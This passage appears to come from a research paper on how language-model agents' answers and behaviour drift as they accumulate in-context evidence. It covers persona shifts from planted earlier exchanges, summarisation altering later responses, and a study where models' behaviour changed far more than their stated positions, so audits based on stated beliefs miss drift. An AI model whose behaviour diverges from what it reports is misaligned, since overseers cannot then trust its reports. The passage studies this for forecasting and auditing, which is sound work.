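In the curve-fitting experiments, the researchers chose the context, so the number of examples was a good measure of the evidence. An agent's own choices, however, affect how much evidence each step provides. The formula could be adapted, following Kowalyshyn and colleagues' $\rho_k N$, by counting only the steps that are informative about the behaviour. But the share of informative steps isn't constant for an agent. In Example 2, it equals the agent's belief in task B, so an agent that doubts B also learns slowly. A sigmoid with fixed parameters would therefore predict the switch too early in many runs.

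The persona experiments relate more closely to self-confirmation. Bigelow and colleagues presented each example as an earlier exchange with the model, so the persona's answers appeared to be the model's own. The model then treats them as evidence about how it should answer next. In a real conversation, the model would write these answers itself, and a few uncharacteristic answers could make others more likely. The fitted curves describe how the model responds to a history that somebody else wrote, so a forecaster would have to simulate how the model produces its own.

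Many agents also replace old records with summaries when their context fills up. Li and colleagues' results imply that this can change how an agent responds to later evidence even if its current answers stay the same. To detect such a change, an auditor would have to test the agent with new evidence after the replacement.

In one condition of the study by Geng and colleagues, models searched for their own material on an assigned topic. Their stated positions changed in 1.7% to 10.8% of cases, compared with 6.7% to 27.2% when they read assigned texts. The researchers attribute the smaller change partly to the models keeping only short excerpts and summaries. Behaviour changed in 8.1% to 24.7% of cases, almost as much as after assigned reading. GPT-5 changed its stated position in 1.7% of cases but its behaviour in 9.9%, so a forecast based on its stated beliefs would have missed most of the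 drift.
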